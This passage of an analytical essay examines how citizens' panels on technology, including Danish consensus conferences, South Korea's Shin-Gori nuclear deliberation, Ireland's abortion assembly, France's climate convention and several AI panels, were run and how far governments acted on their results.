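Biotechnology companies claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. The journalist Michael McCarthy reported that the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this. The companies relied on a statistical analysis that grouped similar answers, but people who agree will fill in a form in similar ways without anyone organising them. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetic modification, published parts of the official report in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). According to the report, a check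 on a random sample of 200 forms found three with an identical list of questions, and the organisers found no other sign of an organised response. The forms did overrepresent South West England, which produced 22% of them but has 8% of the population.

The organisers screened candidates for the small groups to keep activists out, but this also removed many of the people who knew most about the subject. Levidow objects that this treated uninformed people as the only genuine public. He has a point, but a government that wants to know what most people would think after studying the subject for a while needs to hear from people who have not yet made up their minds. Seventy-seven people are also too few to measure that precisely, because the margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

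Neither group seems to have had much influence. Rowe and colleagues found that the government set its later policy with no clear input from the debate. A House of Commons committee, in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), called the exercise "an opportunity missed" and blamed the government for setting far too tight a deadline and providing too little money. The reviews of the science and economics that should have informed the public came out too late. In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew the crop three weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Commercial growing did not begin because Bayer withdrew, not because the public stopped it.

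### Managing dissent

Levidow argues that events like these mostly helped governments manage opposition, rather than making biotechnology more democratic. The sponsoring governments were usually committed to biotechnology already, and they framed the issue as how to limit the risks and increase the benefits of particular products. A panel that accepted this framing would discuss labels and safety tests, and would have little room to ask who should control farming or whether other methods would be better. In Levidow's account, the critics' objections became proposals for regulation, and the government never had to defend its commitment to the technology.

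In Britain, members of the 1994 panel talked among themselves about who was "in control" of the technology, but their report reduced this mostly to safety controls and patents. A German exercise of 1991–92 supports Levidow better, although it was not a consensus conference. A ministry that was promoting biotechnology funded the exercise, in which about 50 people, including representatives of companies, regulators and environmental groups, assessed crops that tolerate weedkillers. The environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers refused.

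Critics in the German exercise had to produce evidence of harm, but approval did not depend on showing any benefit. The environmental groups walked out before the end, partly because they could not keep up with the expert reports. One of their experts complained that the organisers could "destroy participation by throwing paper on top of people". Wolfgang van den Daele, who coordinated the exercise, replied that people who present their position as scientific must accept the judgement of science on questions of fact. His reply is fair on questions of fact, but science could not settle which alternatives the group should have compared.

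Organisers can ask broader questions. In May 1998 a Swiss panel discussed "electricity and society", a month before the French panel discussed genetically modified crops and food. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares the two conferences and argues that how democratic a conference is depends heavily on how the organisers initially frame the issue.

Lars Klüver, who worked at the Board for many years, is the best-known defender of the Danish panels. In *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, Klüver (1998) argues that lay people are open-minded, responsible and pragmatic when they can make up their minds on their own terms. He thinks they do as well as an ethicist could and have more political credibility than any single academic. This answers doubts about lay panels' competence, but not Levidow's complaint that organisers don't let panels work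 on their own terms.

A better reply is that none of the panels simply approved what the sponsors wanted. The British panel opposed the government on patents, the French panel harshly criticised the gap between companies' publicity and reality, and the Danish panel of 1999 wanted to stop a few companies from controlling modified food. Levidow himself accepts that participation in Denmark made the government more accountable for how it regulated modified crops. He also relied largely on other people's accounts, and attended only the public conclusion of the British conference.

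Still, he seems right about the limits of the question. A panel can criticise every condition attached to a technology without considering whether the technology should exist. If a government asked a panel how to make AI hacking tools safe, the members would have to reject their brief to recommend that nobody build the tools.

### The end of the public Board

The Danish parliament created the Board as a temporary body in 1986 and made it permanent in 1995. In November 2011 a plan to close it appeared in the negotiations over the 2012 budget. The heads of similar organisations in EPTA, the network of European bodies that advise parliaments on technology, wrote to the president of parliament in protest. They praised the Board as a pioneer of public participation and pointed out that it was leading a €5.4 million European project (EPTA, 2011).

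The protest failed, and the law abolishing the Board, Folketinget's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), received royal assent on June 18, 2012. The law is about a page long and contains no reasons. The plan was part of a budget, so the most likely reason was to save money, and there is no sign that parliament was punishing the Board for a panel's conclusions.

Parliament had the authority to close the Board, and it did so easily despite the Board's international reputation and 25 years of experience. A public body that runs panels on dangerous technologies could be closed the same way, and a government would have a stronger motive to close it if its panels kept opposing an industry the government wanted to promote. Guaranteeing the body's funding for a fixed term, or requiring a large majority to abolish it, would make this harder.

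The Board's staff carried on as a private non-profit foundation from June 20, 2012. According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, outside clients fund the foundation, and these have included Danish municipalities, government agencies and the European Commission. It can therefore hold a panel only when a client is willing to pay for it, and that client will usually have a say in what the panel discusses.

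## What happened when governments asked citizens' assemblies for a decision?

Danish panels gave advice that parliament was free to ignore. But in 2017 South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, said his government would follow a panel's decision on two unfinished nuclear reactors "no matter what". Ireland and France also turned to panels on questions their politicians had struggled to settle, abortion in Ireland and climate policy in France.

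### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

Moon had promised in his election campaign to scrap the reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, near Ulsan. Almost 4 million people lived within 30 km of the site, and the country's strongest recorded earthquake had struck less than 50 km away in 2016, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). But the project was 28.8% complete and had already cost about $1.4 billion. In June 2017 Moon said he would seek a "social consensus" before deciding. The state-run operator then stopped work for three months, which it expected to cost about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

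This is probably the closest a panel has come to deciding whether a country should keep or abandon a technology, although South Korea's 24 working reactors would have kept running either way. The process was based on a prime minister's directive rather than a law, according to a Korean evaluation, *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* (주, 이 and 박, 2019). The directive set up a committee to organise the deliberation.

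The committee interviewed 20,006 people by telephone, and 5,981 of them were willing to take part. It chose 500 of these by lot, balancing them by sex, age and existing opinion of the reactors. It balanced by opinion in case one side had volunteered more readily than the other. Of the 500, 471 completed the process.

According to Participedia, over the next month the members received 11 video lectures and a 70-page book in which each side made its case. Half the copies put the case for finishing the reactors first, and the other half put it second. Experts checked both sides' figures, but nobody checked the other claims. The members then spent October 13 to 15 together at a forum in Cheonan. In each of four sessions, they heard from both sides, talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and put questions to the speakers.

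The committee's surveys show how opinion changed.

| Survey | Finish the reactors | Abandon them | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| By telephone, before the members met | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the forum | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the forum | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| End of the forum, with no "undecided" option | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

The process mostly helped undecided members make up their minds, and nearly two thirds of them came down in favour of finishing the reactors, assuming few others switched sides. Support rose for both finishing and abandoning construction, and among members who had an opinion, the share in favour of finishing barely changed, from 57% at the start to 59% at the end. This shift is more modest than the committee's chair, Kim Ji-hyung, suggested when he said that members had become "increasingly convinced" that construction should resume (Jung,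 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

*Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that about 130 members were undecided before the forum and about 13 after it. Three days of argument may have done more to help members decide than the weeks of reading, or they may have put off choosing until they had to.

*Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) reports a final head count of 275 to 196. The majority's share was therefore 58.4%, slightly below the published 59.5%, presumably because the committee weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of error was under 4 points, so the result was clear on either figure.

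The committee also asked members about the future of nuclear power in general, and 53.2% wanted to reduce it, 35.5% wanted to keep it at its current level and 9.7% wanted to expand it. Many members had therefore voted both to finish two reactors and to rely less on nuclear power. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, infers that they cared most about safety but thought the country could not switch to renewable energy immediately. Ko Haksoo, a legal scholar, suspected that asking both questions had encouraged members to avoid either extreme. He may be right, but the two votes are consistent, because someone can want to finish the partly built reactors without wanting to build more.

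Moon accepted the result two days after the committee announced it and asked supporters of his pledge to do the same, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. He kept his policy of building no new reactors, but his successor dropped it. By January 2026 the government was expected to go ahead with two new reactors after a poll in which 70% of respondents supported building them, as Asia Economy's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey* reported. Moon could carry out the vote to finish Shin-Gori 5 and 6 with an immediate order, but the vote to reduce nuclear power needed every later government to agree.

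### Complaints about the Korean process

The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, by a reporter who wanted the reactors scrapped, argues that Moon should have kept his promise to voters instead of passing the decision to 471 strangers. 주 and his co-authors report a similar criticism, that such panels let governments avoid responsibility. But Moon had some reason to ask a panel, because opinion on the reactors was split and his victory did not show that most voters agreed with him about them.

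The same reporter blames the result partly on the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of money already spent. The $1.4 billion was gone whatever the panel decided. But finishing a reactor that is nearly 30% complete costs less than building a new one, which is a good reason to finish it. Other commentators worried instead that the government's decision to halt construction first had put pressure on members to vote against the reactor.

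Both sides also questioned the committee's fairness. In September the delegation in favour of construction (신고리 5,6호기 공론화위원회 건설재개 측 대표단, 2017) complained that the committee had asked the government to stop state-funded institutes and the operator from campaigning for the reactors, while the government kept promoting its nuclear phase-out. Even after winning, the Korean Nuclear Society (한국원자력학회, 2017) regretted the limits on which experts could take part and the use of unverified data.

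Kim and Yim found signs that the last speech members heard had influenced them. When the final survey asked what the government should do next, members mentioned the people living near the plants 189 times, more often than they mentioned the electricity supply. The study materials had barely touched on compensating or relocating these people, but a speaker for the side that wanted to abandon the reactors had raised the issue just before the survey. That the speech caused these answers is a guess, and the speaker's side lost the vote anyway, but it suggests that organisers should be careful about who speaks last.

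More seriously, the people living near the reactors got no special say, although an accident would hurt them first. A national sample gives a resident of Ulsan the same chance of a seat as a resident of Seoul, 300 km away. Members also complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people to discuss anything properly, and that they spent much of it agreeing on a question for the speakers.

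Studying a technology does not always lead people to keep it. Japan's government held a deliberative poll on nuclear power in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster, and support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, adds that the Japanese sample was much less representative than the Korean one, that campaigners and industry had no role, and that the government was far less committed to the result.

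### From an Irish assembly to a referendum

Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution in 1983. It gave a pregnant woman and her unborn child an equal right to life, which ruled out nearly all abortions, and only another referendum could change it. After politicians had avoided the subject for years, both houses of parliament agreed in 2016 to set up a Citizens' Assembly and gave it a list of topics. The assembly's *Final Report on Manner in which Referenda are Held Fixed Term Parliaments* lists them, starting with the Eighth Amendment.

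A polling company recruited 99 members at random, and a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, chaired the assembly. The members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and women affected by the law. The public sent in about 12,000 submissions.

In April 2017, 87% of the members voted that the Eighth Amendment should not stay as it was, according to SPUC's *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*. They then voted to replace it rather than simply repeal it, which confused people who had spent years campaigning for repeal. I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly* attributes the confusion partly to the order of the ballots. In the next ballot, 57% chose to let parliament decide the law on abortion rather than write detailed rules into the constitution.

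In the last ballots, members voted on what parliament should allow. About two thirds supported abortion on request, at least in early pregnancy. When asked about particular reasons, 78% supported it where the woman's health was at risk, 80% where the foetus had an abnormality unlikely to be fatal, and 72% for social or economic reasons, according to IBTimes UK's *Citizen's Assembly votes overwhelmingly to liberalise Ireland's abortion laws*. The organisers had changed the wording and structure of the ballot that weekend, which delayed the vote (The University Times, 2017, *Citizens’ Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access*). SPUC, which campaigns against abortion, drew attention to a witness from BPAS, a British charity that provides abortions, but the assembly had also heard from opponents of reform.

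None of these votes changed the law, but they gave politicians evidence that a cross-section of the public, after months of hearing both sides, wanted to go much further than most parties had dared to propose.

A committee of members from both houses then reviewed the recommendations. It supported abortion on request up to 12 weeks, but rejected the assembly's wider grounds later in pregnancy, such as non-fatal abnormalities. Unlike the assembly's members, the committee's members would have to defend the narrower proposal to their voters. The two houses also had the legal power to call a referendum, which the assembly lacked, and they used it in the spring of 2018. The government published its planned law before the vote so that people could see what a yes vote would lead to.

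In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the Eighth Amendment, on a turnout of nearly 65%, and parliament legalised abortion later that year. The referendum answered Lafont's objection to blind deference because voters could decide for themselves.

Ireland's public vote slightly exceeded the assembly's 64% for abortion on request, which Bloomii's *The Citizens' Assembly* calls remarkable, but the two votes were on different questions. The referendum asked whether to remove the constitutional ban, and on that subject the assembly had voted 87% against keeping the amendment as it was. Many Irish people already wanted reform, so the referendum might have passed without an assembly. The assembly seems to have persuaded politicians that it was safe to hold a referendum.

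The assembly's other topics show how much depended on whether politicians wanted an answer. According to the Institute for Government, Ireland's formal procedure requires a government to explain why it rejects a recommendation. But when Climate Home News reviewed the results in *Ireland’s world-leading citizens’ climate assembly*, the government had not responded to the recommendations on ageing, referendums or fixed-term parliaments.

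### "Without filter" in France

The French convention grew out of the "yellow vest" protests, which began in November 2018 over a planned rise in the carbon tax and other measures that protesters thought unfair to the poor. In April 2019 President Emmanuel Macron announced a panel on climate policy and promised to submit its proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the officials who make regulations.

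France's prime minister asked 150 people chosen by lot to find ways of cutting the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, with a team of lawyers to turn their ideas into draft laws. The assembly cost €6.7 million. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) draws on the notes of some 30 researchers who watched it.

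The organisers divided the work into housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and labour. This left out how France generates its electricity, including nuclear power. But the members had some control over the agenda. When economists came to explain the carbon tax, a few members interrupted to say they were not there to make up for the government's failures. The convention never returned to the subject, although at least 45% of the members had supported raising the tax when they arrived.

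The members approved 149 proposals and rejected one, a cut in the working week from 35 hours to 28, which many thought unrealistic. Nearly all the approved proposals got at least 85% of the vote, though a lower speed limit on motorways got 60%. Giraudet and colleagues think these majorities were partly due to the voting method. Members voted on 44 blocks of up to 13 proposals, so they could reject a proposal only by rejecting its whole block. They also voted without any estimate of whether the proposals together would meet the 40% target.

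A week later Macron said he would support 146 of the 149 proposals. He rejected the speed limit, a 4% tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The number he delivered depends on how delivery is defined.

| Who counted | Accepted as proposed | Accepted in part or altered | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macron, in June 2020 | 146 (98%) | – | 3 (2%) |
| Carbone 4, a consultancy, after the climate law | 18 (12%) | 105 (70%) | 26 (17%) |
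| Averchenkova and colleagues, in 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The figures in Carbone 4's *Climate law analysis* would let a critic say that the French government kept 12% of its promise and a minister say that it acted on 83% of the proposals. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, conclude that the convention had more influence than people generally assume, partly because it introduced several ideas to the political debate.

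Counting proposals also gives a ban on an advert the same weight as a rule on insulating every home. The government estimated that its climate bill would achieve between half and two thirds of the target, and an official advisory council thought it would achieve less. In February 2021 the members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of the 96 who gave a mark chose zero regardless of what the government had done with the proposal in question, so some were probably voting in protest.

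Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favored proposals that offered incentives over those that regulated, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a panel could get something banned. The government also responded better to detailed proposals, which suggests that a panel recommending a prohibition would do well to draft its text.

The prime minister's letter let the members ask for a referendum, subject to Macron's approval, but between 60% and 80% of them voted against holding one on their practical measures. Some thought the public had not studied the subject as they had. Others expected people to vote on Macron instead of on the climate, or dreaded having to campaign. The members did ask for referendums on changing the constitution, but these needed the agreement of both houses of parliament, and Macron could not get it.

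Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, says the state made a promise it could not keep. Berghmans (2024), an observer of the convention, thinks the promise was ambiguous and some filtering was arguably right. Parliament considered more than 7,000 amendments to the climate bill. It had every right to, because a president cannot promise that elected representatives will pass a text unchanged.

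### Why the results fared differently

| | South Korea | Ireland | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question | The president and his government | Parliament | The prime minister; members chose the measures |
| The question | Finish or abandon two reactors | What to do about one clause of the constitution | How to cut emissions by 40% fairly |
| Legal force of the panel's result | None | None | None |
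| What politicians promised | To follow it | To consider it | To pass it on "without filter" |
| What happened | Construction resumed | Voters removed the clause | A law adopted some proposals, mostly altered |
| Response of the wider public | Many defeated campaigners accepted it; no public vote | 66.4% voted yes | Most people liked the main proposals but distrusted the process |

Moon's promise was more reliable than Macron's because he could carry it out himself. A state-run company was building the reactors, and his government had stopped the work by administrative order. Macron needed parliament for most of what he had promised. Ireland's politicians had promised little, but the process led to a vote that bound them.

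The form of the question also affected how easily people could check whether the government had followed the answer. Anyone could see whether South Korea had resumed building the reactors, while people are still counting how many of the 149 French proposals became law. A panel asked whether to forbid one AI capability would give an answer as easy to check as the Korean one. But private companies build frontier AI, so a president would usually need a law to enforce the panel's answer.

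In all three countries, politicians also decided which questions to ask. Moon did not ask the panel whether to close working reactors, and the French organisers kept nuclear power off the agenda. Ireland's arrangement looks the fairest of the three because members of several parties had to agree on the question in public.

### How often governments act on what panels recommend

Studies of other panels suggest that Ireland and South Korea are exceptions. Giraudet and colleagues review research on nearly 200 panels and conclude that most had little effect, because politicians picked the recommendations they liked. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) finds that national climate assemblies have so far had limited influence, perhaps because governments struggle to fit the recommendations into their policymaking. Griessler (2026) reports that governments across Europe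 adopted some results but often did not turn recommendations into policy. Even South Korea's government did not adopt the outcome of a similar exercise on university entrance the next year.

Nobody has a reliable overall figure for how often governments adopt citizens' assemblies' recommendations. Font, Smith and colleagues note in *Cherry-picking participation* that researchers have rarely compared what happens to proposals from participatory exercises. An overall rate would also be hard to interpret, because a government can have a high rate by adopting only what it already planned, while a panel that introduces a new idea may not see it adopted for years. For comparison, it would help to know how often governments follow expert committees, which they also sometimes ignore.

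openDemocracy's *Scrutiny and citizens’ assemblies* points to a practical weakness. Governments often have to respond to a panel by a certain date, but usually no one has the job of checking whether the response is any good. The French convention was unusual in bringing its members back to mark the government's work, and even they could only give it a low grade.

### Do the losers accept the result?

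Giraudet and colleagues cite studies from the United States, Canada and Ireland in which panels increased public support for a policy. But the French convention can't have persuaded many people. More than 65% of those surveyed supported each measure that the survey described as a possible referendum question, and support had been about as high before the convention published its proposals. By the autumn of 2020 only 42% had heard of the convention, and 74% of those doubted that its members represented the population.

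The French were also inconsistent about citizen panels in general. Only about 30% trusted randomly chosen citizens to deliberate productively on complex issues, yet more than 60% wanted a permanent assembly of 150 such citizens with a veto over laws. This may be because they trusted politicians even less.

A policy can gain support without its opponents coming to accept it. In experiments published in 2019, the Swedish political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended much more on whether they liked it than on how it was made. Procedure still made some difference, and in the survey by James Pow and colleagues, so did feeling similar to an assembly's members.

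Shin-Gori is the most encouraging case. Many environmental groups said they respected the result, even though Moon's own side had lost. But the defeat was only partial, because 53.2% wanted less nuclear power, as Friends of the Earth Korea immediately pointed out. It is hard to know how the groups would have reacted to a complete defeat.

In a later Korean panel, 81.4% of local participants supported more temporary storage for spent fuel at the Wolsong nuclear plant, a review committee reported in 2020. The reporter Moon Chaeseok wrote in *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"* that anti-nuclear groups called the process invalid because it had been hasty and had left out the people of neighbouring Ulsan.

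## What have citizens' panels said about AI?

South Korea's president asked a panel what to do about two reactors. Organisers of panels on AI have asked broader questions, such as how the technology should develop in Europe or which uses of it are acceptable. None of the organisers discussed below asked whether a frontier capability, such as skill at hacking, should exist.

Members of three panels had some freedom to say that AI should be stopped from doing certain things, and they made limited use of it.

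| Panel | Members | Time together | Closest the members came to a prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2020 | 50 | 60 hours | No large-scale use of biometrics until there are laws |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | EU power to force AI systems off the market |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Four days | Limits on AI's capacity to make decisions by itself |

The British members wanted to delay a use of AI, and the Belgian members wanted a power of withdrawal. The Swiss wording is closest to a prohibition because it concerns what AI systems can do. None of the three recommendations had legal force.

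### Britain's council on biometrics

Biometric technologies identify people by their bodies, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, called for a halt to facial recognition until the conditions for using it responsibly were in place. The next year it set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council to find out what informed members of the public would accept.

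*The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) describes how the council's 50 members met in Bristol and Manchester, then online once the pandemic began. They heard from police strategists, developers, regulators and campaigners. A market research agency recruited the members to cover a range of backgrounds and attitudes to data, rather than choosing them by lot. The institute also held separate workshops for disabled people, people from ethnic minorities and LGBTQI+ people, because earlier research suggested that biometrics often harm these groups more.

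The members had to say which uses of biometric technologies were acceptable. They could reject a use, but their task assumed that the technologies would exist. One of their 30 recommendations was that nobody should roll out biometric technologies on a large scale until there were laws to govern them. In others, they rejected the use of biometrics for social control and asked for an independent body that could license or refuse particular uses.

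Small groups wrote the recommendations separately, and the full council did not have to agree on them. One group wanted recognition technology to be 99% accurate for police work and at least 95% accurate elsewhere, while another wanted 100%. No recognition system is always right, so a literal 100% requirement would ban them all. Danish consensus conferences tended to drop proposals that divided their members. The British method kept such proposals, but readers can't tell how many of the 50 members wanted to delay the rollout.

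The delay also resembles what the institute had asked for in 2019, and the institute chose the evidence the panel saw. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute's project summary, *The Citizens' Biometrics Council*, lists an oversight group that included officials from the data protection regulator and the Metropolitan Police, and a director of Yoti, a company that sells identity checks.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took the most interest in the results, but it could not have imposed the delay even if it had agreed. The ICO's *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021) mentioned the council in a paragraph on public attitudes and said that the commissioner's role was not "to endorse or ban particular technologies".

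In November 2022 the ICO brought 30 of the members back for three online workshops, lasting just over five hours in total, to comment on its planned guidance for organisations that use biometrics. *Listening to the public* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) reports that many were pleased that the ICO had taken account of their earlier recommendations on bias, consent and transparency. They were less sure that it could enforce anything, and several doubted that a fine of a few million pounds would worry a very large company. When the organisers asked whether specific rules or general guidance mattered more, 25 of the 29 who answered chose specific rules.

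They got guidance, and the ICO said their views had helped it frame what the law expects of organisations. Those views may have been a useful counterweight, because when the ICO opened its draft to public consultation the following year, it received only 49 responses, most from employers, suppliers of biometric systems and trade associations.

The council's members mainly asked for legislation, which only Parliament could pass, and they wanted it to come before deployment. In August 2025 the government announced ten more vans for live facial recognition, and that December it was still consulting on a legal framework for police use of the technology.

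### Belgium's vision of AI

Belgium's government held its panel in early 2024, during its six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. The organisers sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 positive replies, according to the presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. They drew 60 people from those who replied, deliberately including extra people aged 16 to 24. Each member received €320, and only three dropped out.

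The organisers suggested that members discuss how AI might develop in the EU rather than recommend what the EU should or should not do. They worried that advice on technical details would soon be outdated. They also chose not to explain how AI systems work, because they thought the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". On the first day, the members saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications and came up with their own topics and questions.

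The timing limited the panel even more than the brief did. The European Parliament approved the AI Act, with its list of banned practices, between the panel's first and second weekends, so the members could comment on the law but not add to it.

They still wanted the EU to be able to force companies to remove AI systems from the European market if somebody misused the technology or the company broke European rules. They suggested assessing every use of AI against environmental and social criteria, and fining suppliers whose systems failed, to discourage "useless applications". A large enough fine might stop a company from developing such a system. They did not want AI to prescribe drugs by itself. They also wanted global agreements on AI, and pointed to the landmine treaty, which some countries adopted first and others joined later.

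The members also wanted neutral, independent experts to advise governments, and elected officials to make the final decisions and explain how they had used the advice.

Members answered the same questionnaire at the start and the end. These are some of the average scores, where 5 means complete agreement or trust and 1 means none.

| Statement or question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
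| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The panel's members became much more comfortable with AI during those two months, but the cause is unclear. No control group answered the questionnaire twice without attending, so changes in the news could explain part of the shift. The demonstrations could explain more of it, since people who spend a day trying useful applications will probably think better of the technology. The fall in concern about jobs is particularly strange, because the members warned in their own report of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions.

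Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, are much more critical. They observed the Belgian panel and an earlier European one on virtual worlds, and compared the demonstrations to a trade show. They argue that both panels built support for policies that large technology companies had already shaped, which they call "citizenwashing". They accept that citizens may simply agree with existing policy, but object that industry had lobbied heavily over that policy and that the panels' design left little room to contest it.

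Some of the panel's conclusions fit this account. The members wanted Europe to invest more in AI, relax the rules on public investment in it and make decisions faster, changes that many technology companies would also like. But they also called monopolies in AI a danger to democracy, and were surprised that the AI Act treated deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as low risk. Petit and Oleart's criticism seems fairer as a criticism of how the organisers set up the panel than of what the members wrote.

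Two senior politicians welcomed the panel's work, but neither committed to a particular measure. When the members presented their report in May 2024, the Belgian prime minister told them that the results "can feed into the policies" of the EU, according to *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU. A vice-president of the European Commission called the presidency's initiative an important precedent. Maarten Demarsin, one of the organisers, told Democracy Technologies that the panel was never meant to replace legislators.

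*Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run the event, describes the nine messages as "a general direction to follow". Guidance this vague is easy for a government to praise, because nobody can show later that the government acted against it.

The members correctly warned about one danger, people spreading fake nude images, and wanted quick penalties for illegal deepfakes. Two years later, European negotiators agreed to ban AI that makes such images, though the Grok scandal seems to have influenced them more than the panel's warning.

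### Forty people from 7,000 letters

The EPFL AI Center, part of the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking regions. The organisers wrote to all of them, inviting each recipient to take a short survey about AI and asking whether they could spend four days at the assembly.

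According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered the survey, and 177 of them were interested and available. The organisers drew the assembly's 40 members from those 177. About 2.5% of the people who received a letter were willing to take part, so the assembly could not have included the rest.

The organisers compared the people at each stage, which few organisers do so openly.

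| | Answered the survey (734) | Available for four days (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Live in the canton of Vaud, where the assembly met | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Place themselves at 8 to 10 on a scale from left (0) to right (10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Volunteers were better educated, lived closer to the venue and were less often on the political right. A weighted draw corrected some of this, overcorrecting for education but leaving the right slightly underrepresented. The panel was so small that the 8.1% was three people.

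The draw could correct only for the traits that the organisers had chosen to balance, which were canton, sex, age, education and political position. Unlike South Korea's committee, they did not balance the panel by opinion of the technology, although the survey had asked about it. The Swiss organisers had no information about the 6,266 people who never replied. They suspected that the technical subject had put off people who felt they knew too little about AI, and those people may well have had different worries.

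The 40 members chose their own topics, so they could have proposed a prohibition. They began with eight groups of issues and reduced them to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations apart from AI ones, and responsible use. For each topic they wrote proposals addressed to society and to politicians. According to the report, there are 20 proposals, although its English version lists only 19.

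Among other things, the members asked for a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, and a task force on cybercrime. They also wanted an independent body to audit AI against ethical standards. They did not propose a list of banned uses, a power to withdraw dangerous systems, or a limit on what developers may build.

The strongest demand is in the preamble, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". The members say they do not want AI to make decisions in their place, and call for limits on the "autonomous decision-making capacity of AI systems". Taken literally, this would restrict a capability that developers are working hard to increase in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. But the members may only have meant that people should keep control over decisions that affect them, which would be a rule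 about how AI is used.

The organisers compiled the preamble from remarks members made at the end of the assembly. Nobody had turned this demand into a proposal with details of which decisions and systems the limit would cover or who would enforce it, so a politician who wanted to act on it would have to work those out alone.

Its absence from the proposals is a little surprising, because 63% of the people who answered the survey said they were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 81% said the same about malicious uses such as hacking. Lack of time is probably part of the explanation, since the members had one day to write, discuss and approve all their proposals, and a labelling scheme is much easier to draft in a day than a limit on autonomy. They may also have thought that Switzerland could do little about frontier systems, because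 none of the leading AI companies is based there.

The choice of speakers could also have influenced the members. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction to AI, and the members went on to recommend long-term public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. This is awkward for an organiser that wants to be seen as neutral. Still, the members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 on average. Like the Belgians, they also left with a more favourable opinion of AI than they started with.

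The EPFL AI Center published the results in February 2026 as a basis for further discussion. No government had commissioned them, and no minister had promised to reply.

### A poll on Colorado's law

In October 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, directed by James Fishkin, held a deliberative poll on a specific AI law. Colorado had passed the law in 2024 to regulate automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the law required companies that used high-risk systems to assess them for discrimination and to tell people before a system made an important decision about them.

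The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67 people. Using control groups gives it an advantage over the Belgian and Swiss assemblies, because if a control group's opinions also change, the organisers know that the discussions were not the only cause.

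The Colorado groups were so small that, if opinion were evenly divided, participants and controls would have to differ by about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, compared with about 9 points for the national groups.

A deliberative poll also gives participants less freedom than an assembly does. They discuss and rate proposals that the organisers have written, so they can support a prohibition only if the organisers propose one. In this poll the proposals came from the Colorado law, which covers predictive systems, such as software that scores job applicants, but not generative AI. The results therefore could not have shown much about participants' views on frontier capabilities.

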